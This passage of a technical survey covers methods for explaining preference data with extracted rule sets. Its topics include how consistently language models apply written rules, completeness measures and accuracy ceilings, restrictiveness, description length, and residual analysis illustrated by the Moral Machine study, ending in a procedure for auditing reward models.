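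LightGBM can approximate a count by adding up many trees, yet it did not reliably beat the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues infer that the language model has an advantage because it applies an opaque policy of its own, not because they chose a poor transparent executor. That is plausible, but the language model also had more information about the rules. A vote records only which response is more polite, not by how much, and a sensible reader would take the size of the difference into account.

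### The votes also depend on the model

A majority vote combines votes transparently, but each vote depends on how a language model interprets a rule. Clifford and colleagues gave the same rules and pairs to all six models and compared the results. Two models agreed on whether a rule applied 82.8% of the time. When both marked a rule as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time.

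Part of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers ran the same model twice on the same rules, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time, even at a sampling temperature of zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness. About 20 of the roughly 28 points of disagreement between models would therefore be expected just from running one model twice. The other eight are better evidence that models interpret rules differently. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average, and without it two models agreed on about 75% of votes. ICAI+ barely helped, as vote agreement rose only to 73.0% and agreement on whether a rule applied fell to 80.9%.

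Longer and more careful documents have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec, a detailed description of how its models should behave. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the chatbot declined. Gemini judged the refusal compliant because the spec lets the chatbot push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude judged it non-compliant because the spec lets users have their own material transformed. Zhang and colleagues had generated the prompts to force trade-offs between values, so agreement on ordinary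 requests is probably higher.

### How closely language models follow written criteria

Clifford and colleagues compared a language model with outside executors. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked language models against their own scores. Each model compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a regression,

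oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ,

where oᵢ is the overall verdict on comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the model's score on criterion j, and the weights βⱼ can take any values. A second version added squares and products of the scores. The criteria left 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Undisclosed weights cannot account for this, since the regression was free to find them. What remains is some mixture of criteria outside the rubric, more complicated ways of combining the scores, and randomness.

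Another test is to remove the criteria. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight language models rank anonymised medical answers using five written criteria, and then again on overall quality alone. The two rankings ordered pairs of answers the same way 91.5% of the time, which could simply mean that the models already judged by similar criteria. But the models also favoured their own answers by about 1.2 places with or without the criteria, though this preference was not part of the criteria.

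A model may even keep its verdict when the criterion is reversed. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the criteria for medical answers and asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge the same answers again. Ideally its verdict would always have flipped, but it flipped in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. Both Qwen2.5-7B and the model that wrote the reversed criteria are small, so stronger judges may do much better.

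Pan and colleagues tested whether models would report when a rubric did not determine a winner. They gave six open-weight models the result on each criterion but not the responses, and told them to answer "underdetermined" whenever criteria conflicted and not to use majority voting. With reasoning turned off, the models answered correctly on every pair without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and that response always won on more criteria.

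Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so better models can follow an explicit instruction to abstain. A rubric that leaves the trade-off unstated is a harder test. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses under such a rubric, it picked a winner without declaring the extra assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The executor in Clifford and colleagues' experiment could not abstain.

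### Is the reader part of the rule?

One could object that this holds rules to an impossible standard. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue that a general principle can leave its application to a particular case open. Law works this way too. Buyl and colleagues quote the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak: "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion". On this view, a majority vote grossly oversimplifies how people use rules, and an intelligent reader should apply them.

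The objection is sound if the rules and the model will always be used together. A developer who wants GPT-4o to label new pairs with an extracted list should care about the accuracy of that combination. The objection is weaker for an audit, in which a person reads the list to learn what a reward model favours, because the auditor interprets the rules with their own judgement rather than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o resolved most conflicts between rules in favour of caution, its score would include the benefit of that habit, but the auditor would not find the habit in the list.

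Legal systems also constrain how people interpret laws, through precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using five open-weight models and 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers then told all the models to follow a stated method, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. Disagreement generally fell, though some methods did little for some rules, which suggests that at least part of what a model contributes when it interprets a rule can be written down.

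However, agreement between models does not prove that the text settles a question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that models could all choose the same reading when several are legitimate, which would hide the fact that there was a choice. Extracted rules carry this risk because models with similar training may share the same unwritten preferences.

### Reporting the residual twice

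Researchers can report the residual under both a transparent executor, such as a majority vote, and a language model, and treat the difference as an estimate of unwritten policy. In Clifford and colleagues' results, the label residual under the original method was 39.3% with the majority vote and 35.5% with the language model. With ICAI+, it was 35.4% and 34.5%. Researchers should also report the share of pairs on which the two executors differ, because executors whose residuals are one point apart can still decide a fifth of the pairs differently. They should report the number of ties as well, since an arbitrary tie-break makes the transparent executor look worse for reasons unrelated to policy. Because a language model casts the votes, they should repeat the count with votes from a second model.

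Pairs on which the executors differ can also help researchers improve the list. If the language model's verdicts regularly differ from the vote by favouring accuracy over brevity, researchers can add that priority as a rule and run both executors again on new pairs. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend, for any rubric that leaves a winner undecided, stating the extra assumption and recording separately which verdicts depend on it.

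## How much there was to explain: ceilings and completeness

A rule set that matches 66% of held-out labels leaves a label residual of 34%. If the best possible predictor could match only 68%, the rules have found nearly everything there was to find, but if it could match 95%, they have missed most of it. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with an accuracy of 55%, which is strikingly good for predicting a stock's movement from its past returns but extremely weak for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets.

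### Irreducible error and completeness

The irreducible error is the error that remains when someone makes the best possible prediction from a given set of inputs. In a later version of the paper, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a theory's completeness as

(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_irreducible),

where each E is an average error on new data and the naive prediction is something like a random guess. For preference pairs, this is the rules' agreement minus the naive agreement, divided by the ceiling minus the naive agreement. With coin flips as the naive guess, rules that match 66% of labels are 89% complete if the ceiling is 68%, and 36% complete if it is 95%.

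The ceiling on accuracy depends on how divided annotators are. If a share η of them would choose the first response in a pair, the best prediction is the majority's choice, which is right with probability max(η, 1 − η). The ceiling is the average of this probability over all pairs.

This applies to human labels, but a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its choices have a ceiling of 100% and all of the model residual can in principle be explained. The rubrics that Sodhi and colleagues optimised against a reward model matched about 76% of its choices, so they were about 52% complete.

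One of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples can be restated in terms of rules. Two rules each favor one response in every pair, and they conflict on half of the pairs. When the rules agree, people always choose the response they favor. When the rules conflict, people split evenly in one dataset and follow the first rule 90% of the time in another. A list that gives the rules equal weight, and flips a coin when they conflict, is right on 75% of pairs in both datasets. That is the ceiling in the first dataset, so the list is 100% complete. In the second, the ceiling is 95% and the list is only 56% complete, because it doesn't give the first rule priority.

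Completeness also depends on which naive guess the rules are compared with. Suppose the rules match 66% of labels and the ceiling is 76%. If the naive guess is a coin flip, which matches 50%, the rules are 62% complete. If the naive guess is always picking the longer response, and that matches 58%, the rules are 44% complete.

### A large error and a small improvement

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the measure on theories of human behaviour. In one experiment, 179 students looked at 50 lotteries and stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each one. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people evaluate risk, reduced the error to 67.38. Because students gave different answers about the same lottery, even the best possible prediction had an error of 65.58. The theory was therefore 95%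 complete, meaning that it achieved 95% of the possible reduction in error.

In another experiment, online workers wrote strings of eight coin flips meant to look random. The task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of 0.5 yields an error of 0.25. The best model, which assumes that people alternate too much, reduced this to 0.2492, and the best possible prediction reduced it to 0.2441. The introduction to the 2019 paper describes the model as 24% complete, but these errors and the paper's own table give 14%. The 2021 version also gives 14%, and it revises the figure for prospect theory to 92%. The contrast between the two models is much the same with either set of figures. Predicting the lottery answers better requires new information, such as how each student answered other questions, whereas the coin-flip data still contain patterns that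 the model misses.

The same theory can have different ceilings in different cases. Fudenberg and colleagues used a model to predict people's moves in unfamiliar games. It was wrong 49% of the time on one set of games and 44% on another, yet it was 68% complete on both, because play was harder to predict in the first set. On a third set, where one move had a clear advantage against a random opponent, it was 97% complete. Comparisons between preference datasets have the same problem. Henneking and Beger's rules matched more labels on UltraFeedback than on harmlessness data, but without knowing the two ceilings, we can't tell which list captured more of what was predictable.

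### Why a lookup table fails for text

The economists estimated these ceilings with a lookup table. They split the answers into ten parts, averaged each lottery's answers across nine of them, and used those averages to predict the tenth. They repeated this, holding out each part in turn. The table doesn't rely on any theory of risk. With enough answers per lottery, it comes close to the best possible prediction from the prizes and probabilities alone.

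Estimating the ceiling with a lookup table requires many repeats of each case. The lottery data had 179 answers per lottery, and the coin-flip data had about 164 strings for each possible sequence of seven flips. When Fudenberg and colleagues kept only a tenth of the coin-flip data, the table's error rose to 0.2592, which is worse than guessing.

Preference data is usually too sparse to estimate the ceiling with a lookup table. AlpacaEval has four labels per pair, which is unusually many. In most datasets, nearly every pair appears once with one label, so a lookup table would have nothing to average, and it couldn't make predictions for new pairs. Researchers therefore estimate the ceiling in other ways, each of which can err in a particular direction.

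### Substitutes for the ceiling

The usual substitute is a trained reward model. If it matches 76% of held-out labels, the ceiling must be at least about 76%. The ceiling may be higher, since the model may have had too little data or missed a pattern. A reward model therefore gives a lower bound on the ceiling and an upper bound on completeness, as Fudenberg and colleagues note for black-box methods in general. In the earlier worked example, the rules matched 66% of labels and the reward model matched 76%, so the rules are at most 62% complete. If the true ceiling were 85%, they would be 46% complete.

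A stronger model can raise this lower bound if it learns the annotators' preferences. A general-purpose chatbot that judges pairs without such training may score well below the ceiling because its judgments differ from theirs. If a model's training data included a public dataset's labels, the model could reproduce their noise from memory and score above the true ceiling.

Another approach is to have several people label the same pair. The simplest statistic is the share of the time that two annotators agree, but this underestimates the ceiling. If 80% of people prefer the first response in every pair, two random annotators agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while someone who always predicts the first response is right 80% of the time. In general, if a is the average agreement between two independent annotators, the ceiling for predicting one annotator's label lies in the range

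a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The upper end applies when people split in the same proportion on every pair, as in this example. The lower end applies when everybody agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest. An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80%, so rules that match 66% of labels could be from 53% to 89% complete. Narrowing the range requires knowing how agreement varies from pair to pair, which takes more labels per pair.

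With more labels, researchers can compare individuals with the group. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic design preferences with five raters per pair, uses the average share of raters on the majority side, 74.1%, as one of its ceilings. This overestimates how well anyone could predict a single rater. Five people flipping coins would put an average of 69% of their votes on the majority side, although nobody could predict any of them better than chance. The ceiling can also underestimate how well a model could predict the majority vote. When 70% of people prefer a response, a single rater chooses it 70% of the time, but a majority of five chooses it 84% of the time. A model can therefore beat this ceiling legitimately, as *TASTE* acknowledges. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which estimates similar bounds for a range of language tasks, also warns that models may exceed them.

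For questions with a correct answer, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that when one annotator is right, the others are more likely to be right too. This bounds how often annotators are right, which is separate from how predictable their labels are.

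The estimated share of errors due to irreducible noise can depend heavily on the choice of estimator. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines datasets in which several people labelled the emotion in a text. For a classifier that was wrong 38% of the time, this share was 39% with a conservative estimator and 100% with another. The paper recommends reporting a range, which narrows with more annotators per item.

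### The prediction results of "What's In My Human Feedback?"

Movva and colleagues compared the features from their sparse autoencoder with a trained reward model on several preference datasets. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct the difference between two responses' embeddings, 1,536 numbers in all, from the few features active in that pair. The features therefore represent common ways the responses differ. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of some quality and negative when the second does.

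GPT-5 proposes five names for each feature, working from different samples of pairs. GPT-5-mini then uses each name to mark 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the name whose marks best match the feature's values.

To measure how much the features explain, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the feature values. They scored it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the first response a better chance of being chosen in a random pair where the annotator chose it than in a random pair where the annotator chose the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

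Averaged over five datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672, while a reward model the researchers fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. They also fitted a regression to the embedding differences without compressing them into features.

| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | Features | Features' share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
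| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The last column is a completeness score, with the reward model as the ceiling and an AUC of 0.5 as the naive guess. The average score is 67%, as Movva and colleagues report. (Dividing the features' average gain, 0.172, by the reward model's, 0.266, gives 65%.) By the same method, the features achieved 84% of the embeddings' gain. Movva and colleagues' summary, that a few features capture most of the predictable signal, is accurate for four of the datasets but not for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

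*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal that embeddings can predict. That share is measured against the embeddings, which themselves achieve only 77% of the reward model's gain.

### Where the missing signal went

The averages show roughly where the signal was lost. The reward model averages 0.093 higher than the features, and the embeddings fall between them at 0.703. About a third of the gap (0.030) is between the embeddings and the features, and the rest (0.063) is between the reward model and the embeddings.

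The smaller part of the loss comes from reducing 1,536 numbers to about four active features. When the researchers varied the length of the feature list from 16 to 128, using more than 32 features did not improve the average AUC. The larger part was lost before the features were created. A regression on embedding differences cannot recover it, however well someone names the features, because the information either isn't in the embeddings or isn't in a form that a weighted sum can use.

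Some of the gap to the reward model may depend on the prompt, since the same difference between responses can be good for one question and bad for another. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes about a fifth of the gap. Movva and colleagues suggest that correctness may explain another part, because embeddings probably do not encode it well.

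They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly for this reason. The 67% therefore applies to subjective conversations and would probably be lower on a dataset full of coding questions. They also kept only clear-cut comparisons in two of the datasets. For PRISM, they compared the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one, and for Reddit, they required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the other. This probably raised the scores of all three predictors.

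The ceiling is also a lower bound, because it comes from a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An 8-billion-parameter version had almost the same accuracy on the largest dataset (68.7% against 68.6%), so a modest increase in size doesn't seem to matter. A much larger model might still do better. If the true average ceiling were an AUC of 0.80, the features' share of the average gain would fall from 65% to 57%.

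The regression used the features' numerical values, not their written names, which is the most important caveat for auditors. Across seven datasets, the correlation between a feature's values and GPT-5-mini's marks for its name averaged only 0.33, and about 20 of the 32 features had names that passed the test for statistical significance. Someone with only the names would probably predict fewer choices correctly than the regression did. The names are still informative. When annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

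Movva and colleagues also compared their features with rules from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten from each method on five datasets. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 of their 50 features and 21 of the 50 rules still helped predict the labels. Each list therefore captured some predictable structure that the other missed.

### Restrictiveness

A high completeness score can come from a theory so flexible that it would fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this by generating artificial datasets at random, subject to basic constraints such as people preferring more money to less. They fit the theory to each one and define

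restrictiveness = (theory's average error on artificial data) / (baseline's average error on artificial data).

A theory's restrictiveness is 0 if it fits every artificial dataset perfectly and 1 if it does no better than the baseline. The ideal theory is complete and restrictive, meaning that it fits real behaviour but would not have fitted most alternatives. Prospect theory was 95% complete on the lottery data tested, but not very restrictive. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory, was more restrictive but only 27% complete. Some of prospect theory's success may therefore be due to its flexibility, even though the version tested has only three adjustable parameters.

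A finished rule set with a fixed executor gives one answer for each pair, so the flexibility is all in the extraction procedure, which can choose among hundreds of candidate rules. Findeis and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels informally tested this flexibility, and the extracted rules raised GPT-4o's agreement even with reversed preferences. Such flexibility is useful in an auditing tool, but a procedure that can describe both a set of preferences and its opposite doesn't rule out much, so a good fit is weak evidence that people follow simple principles.

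Testing on held-out pairs only partly solves this problem. It catches rules that fit accidents of the training data, but Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) point out in an earlier draft of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* that such tests favour increasingly flexible models as datasets grow. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, adds that these tests cannot distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the data still determine which version of the theory to test. She instead drew the theories' parameters from values in the earlier literature, without fitting them to the lottery data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and disappointment aversion kept 3%. The equivalent for rules would be to extract a list from one dataset and test it on another without reselecting or reweighting the rules.

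### Scoring rules by compression

Completeness and restrictiveness are separate scores, and they often favour different theories. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in a single number using the minimum description length principle, which prefers whichever theory allows the shortest description of the data. The length is

−log P(data) + log Σ P(possible dataset),

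where P is the probability that the theory gives to a dataset after its parameters have been adjusted to fit that dataset as well as possible. The first term is small when the theory fits the real data. The second adds up its best fit to every dataset that could have occurred, so it is large for a flexible theory.

Cueva simulated answers to 50 lotteries from two theories, each with two parameters. When the data came from the simpler theory, expected utility, standard criteria that count parameters identified it only 48% of the time. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests on held-out data, identified it 68% of the time, and description length did so 99% of the time. The flexibility penalty was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the rival theory, a difference that counting parameters misses.

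He also found that a theory can beat chance and still fail to compress the data. In a cooperation game with eight possible strategies, one theory of moral behaviour allowed three, and 55% of the players chose one of those three, compared with the 37.5% expected from random choice. Yet describing the players' choices with the theory took 7% more space than listing them without it.

Cueva applies the idea only to economic experiments, but it also applies to rule sets. Without any rules, recording which response won takes one bit per pair. Rules that are right 66% of the time reduce this to about 0.925 bits, which saves 75 bits per 1,000 pairs. The description must also specify the rules, however. Specifying 30 rules out of 400 candidates takes about 150 bits, which the savings offset after about 2,000 pairs. Specifying five takes 36 bits, which would be offset after about 500 pairs if the five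 were equally accurate. The extra 25 rules are therefore worth including only if they improve the predictions enough to save more than the additional 114 bits.

This calculation doesn't account for writing the candidates or for the executor itself. As with held-out agreement, the fair baseline is the executor's predictions without rules, not a coin flip.

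## Residual analysis: finding the rules that are missing

A completeness score estimates how much predictable structure a list of rules misses, but it doesn't identify the missing rules. To find them, researchers can collect the pairs that the rules predict worst and look for what they share. If the rules repeatedly predict a preference for the longer response when a prompt asks for a one-line answer, but annotators keep choosing the shorter one, the list probably needs an exception for such prompts. Choosing which errors to examine is difficult because the largest ones are often noise.

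### Raw and smoothed residuals

Suppose the rules correctly give the first response a 95% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs. The second response will still win about 50 of those pairs, each with a label residual of 0.95 in size. In another 1,000 pairs, the rules give both responses an even chance, but people choose the first 90% of the time. A rule is clearly missing there, but every residual is only 0.5 in size. A researcher who sorts all 2,000 pairs by residual size and reads the top 50 will see only noise from the first set.

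Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, set out the problem mathematically. Let f(x) be the true value for case x, such as the share of people who would choose the first response. The data are y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ², and g(x) is the prediction of an interpretable model, such as a weighted list of rules. The raw residual is y − g(x), which is the same as the label residual. Its average square is

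E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

Better rules could reduce the first term on the right, which comes from the true residual, f − g, but no rules can reduce the second. The largest misses also become less reliable as a dataset grows, because a larger sample contains larger chance errors.

The researchers' solution is to train a black-box model, such as a neural network, on the same data. They then compare the interpretable model with the black-box model's predictions, f̂(x), instead of with the data. The difference f̂(x) − g(x) is the smoothed residual, and its average square is

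E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

The noise term is gone, but there are two new ones. The last term is the black-box model's own error, and the middle term depends on whether the two models err in related ways. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the smoothed residual is the better guide when

2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ²,

which means that relying on the black-box model adds less error than the noise it removes. They call the method Scientific Regret Minimization, because it counts only the errors that a better model could have avoided.

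Preference data with one label per pair should usually meet this condition. If 70% of people prefer the first response, a single label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A reward model whose probability is off by 20 points has a squared error of only 0.04. With 100 labels per pair, the variance of their average would be 0.0021, and the reward model would have to be within about five points to do better. (Both figures assume that its errors are unrelated to those of the rules.)

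The condition isn't quite sufficient, however. Suppose the black-box model makes the same mistakes as the rules, so that f̂ = g. The left side is then −E[(f − g)²], which is below σ², so the condition holds, but the smoothed residual is zero for every pair. For example, if a reward model and a rule set overvalue length equally, comparing them will not reveal the error. Smoothed residuals can only reveal structure that the black-box model has learned.

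Researchers can't check the condition directly either, because they don't know f. As a rule of thumb, Agrawal and colleagues switched to smoothed residuals once the black-box model predicted held-out data better than the interpretable one.

### The Moral Machine study

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. The team used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were made up of 20 kinds of character, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. Each dilemma is a choice between two options, like a preference pair, but hundreds or thousands of people judged some of them.

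The interpretable model gave each side a value,

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ.

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the inferred weight of that type. The second sum covers moral principles, where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and λₘ is the principle's strength. The model began with two principles, a penalty if saving the side meant swerving and a penalty if its characters were crossing illegally. It converted the difference between the two sides' values into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. The black-box model was a small neural network with over 3,000 parameters, compared with 22 for the choice model. On held-out dilemmas, the network correctly predicted 76.8% of decisions and the choice model 75.6%, so the choice model was missing a little structure.

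The largest raw residual misleadingly suggested a rule that puts pets before people. In that dilemma, the car is heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and it can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people let it kill the humans. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers then looked at 44 similar dilemmas, with equal numbers of humans and pets and no crossing signal, and found that only 11.3% to 25.5% of people let the car kill the humans.

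The odd result can't be ordinary sampling noise, though Agrawal and colleagues call it noise. If the true rate were 17%, a sample of 649 people would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which puts the observed 99.4% more than 50 standard errors away. A recording fault or many repeated submissions seems more likely, though they don't identify a cause. The network was still more reliable than the data here, presumably because it had learned from thousands of comparable decisions.

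The largest smoothed residuals were for dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. Most people saved the human, as the network predicted, but the choice model often predicted the opposite because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The table gives examples from *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier paper on a somewhat smaller part of the data. The percentages are the share of people who saved the character named first.

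| Dilemma | People | Choice model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Old woman crossing illegally, or cat crossing legally | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| Male doctor crossing illegally, or dog crossing legally | 68.8% | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| Boy crossing illegally, or old man crossing legally | 65.0% | 35.3% | 65.9% |

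The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of the signal or the car's direction. This rule would have been hard to justify from the raw residuals, because the largest one pointed against it. A second group of errors, such as the one in the last row of the table, suggested a rule favouring the young.

These two contrasts were among six that the designers of the Moral Machine had built into the dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues added all six, so the residuals had suggested only some of the new rules. The rest came from knowing the experiment's design, and an auditor of a reward model has no such design to consult. Later rounds added contrasts that the designers had not varied on purpose, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of rules.

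| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting choice model | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Empirical upper bound | 80.4% | 0.890 |

The choice model's accuracy rose by only 1.2 points in total, but this closed its whole gap with the network. Completeness, measured against the upper bound with a coin flip as the naive guess, rose from 84% to 88%.

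The upper bound of 80.4% comes from a lookup table that predicts the majority's choice in each dilemma. This bound is probably too high, because the researchers scored the table on the same decisions they used to build it. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may still be structure that the network also missed, and further rounds of comparison with this network would not have revealed it.

### Testing the new rules on new people

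Searching a large dataset for patterns will always turn up some that are due to chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments, fixing the predictions and sample sizes in advance. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

After adding the new rule about humans and animals, the researchers found that the model made errors when the human was a criminal, so the first experiment tested this exception. Participants chose between a dog and a human who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. They saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than for the other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

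The second was about children who cross illegally. A model that adds up the value of each person predicts the same choice between a girl and an old woman if an adult woman joins each side. This mostly held in the Moral Machine data, but when the girl's side was crossing illegally, adding the adult made people less willing to save it. One interpretation is that people excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult. The researchers found the expected difference in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and no significant difference in seven of the eight where they predicted none.

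In the third, participants chose between a man and a woman, or between an athlete and a large person. In the original data, people generally favoured the woman and the athlete. This time there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading towards the favoured person, participants' responses fell about halfway between those for legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading towards the other person, they responded almost as if that person had been crossing illegally. All eight predictions held, including the four that predicted no difference.

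In total, 36 of the 38 predictions were correct. This is strong evidence that smoothed residuals can help find real effects, including some that few people would have thought to test. However, the experiments don't measure how much each effect adds to the model's accuracy, and the later rounds in the table suggest that it is usually very little.

Other psychologists have used the same approach. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a neural network trained on 82.8 million moves by players of the game 4-in-a-row. Researchers used the network to find systematic failures in a model of how people search for moves. They could not have detected these failures from the raw data alone.

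### A procedure for reward models

Researchers can adapt this method to a rule set and a reward model in seven steps. They first divide the pairs into three groups, one for finding rules, one for deciding which to keep and one for the final test.

1. Fit the rules. A language model votes on every rule for every pair, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the reward model's score differences.

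2. Rank the pairs. For each pair, subtract the score difference that the rules predict from the reward model's actual score difference, and put the largest gaps first.

3. Cluster the misses. Group the pairs at the top of the list by the type of prompt, by how the responses differ and by which response the reward model favours. Pairs that the rules predict well are useful for comparison.

4. Name a candidate rule. A person or a language model reads a cluster and describes what the rules overlooked, including the conditions under which it applies.

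5. Add the rule, and have the language model vote on it for all the pairs, since a rule that fits one cluster may do damage elsewhere.

6. Refit all the weights. Keep the new rule only if predictions improve on the second group of pairs, then return to step 2. Stop when new rules no longer help.

7. Confirm the result on the third group, which has played no part in choosing the rules.

The regression in step 1 helps keep a language model's own preferences from hiding a missing rule. A language model may also combine rules poorly. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that a regression over a language model's votes was more accurate and stable than giving a language model the rules, and that adding the rules to its prompt often made its predictions worse.

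RLIE automates a similar loop for classifying text. In each round, it finds the 20 training examples with the largest errors, shows them to a language model with the current rules, and asks for five new or revised rules. It keeps at most ten rules. It measures the errors against raw labels. In some of its tasks, such as detecting fake reviews, labels are matters of fact, but in preference data the 20 largest errors would often be noisy pairs like the 50 at the start of this section. Replacing the labels with a reward model's probabilities would solve this. ICAI+, which rewrites rules after checking where they fail, could use the same substitution.

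Researchers have traditionally done steps 3 and 4 by what Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call the "method of staring". Their paper, *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, uses a language model instead. In their experiment, people chose between two fictitious products using the ratings of four experts whose reliability they knew. The black-box model was Centaur, which was trained on many psychology experiments. The researchers collected the choices that Centaur predicted better than a simple model did, by a set margin, then gave those choices and the simple model's code to Qwen3-32B, which rewrote the code.

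After five rounds, the rewritten models averaged 80.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, and the best of the 30 rewritten models scored 71.7. Several of the rewritten models improved in the same way, by giving extra weight to the most reliable expert. But Binz and colleagues revised and scored the models on the same people's choices, and the criterion doesn't penalise repeated attempts. The best score is therefore probably slightly too low, which is the reason for step 7.

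A candidate rule must also specify when it applies. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and found no preference for lists across a broad mix of prompts, but a strong one on requests for how-to guides. A general rule in favour of lists would predict the broad mix badly, and a regression might give it almost no weight. Grouping prediction errors by type of prompt would make the narrower rule easier to find.

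### When the reward model is the target

The difference between the reward model's prediction and the rules' prediction means different things depending on what researchers want to explain. If they want to explain human choices, it is a smoothed residual, and the reward model stands in for the unknown f. If they want to explain the reward model, its scores are the data. Those scores contain no noise, so σ² is zero, the raw residual is the true residual, and every large residual is a real failure of the rules as applied.

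A language model's votes on the rules can change between runs, which reintroduces some noise. A pair can therefore have a large residual because the model misread a rule, so researchers should repeat the votes on the pairs with the largest residuals before looking for a new rule.

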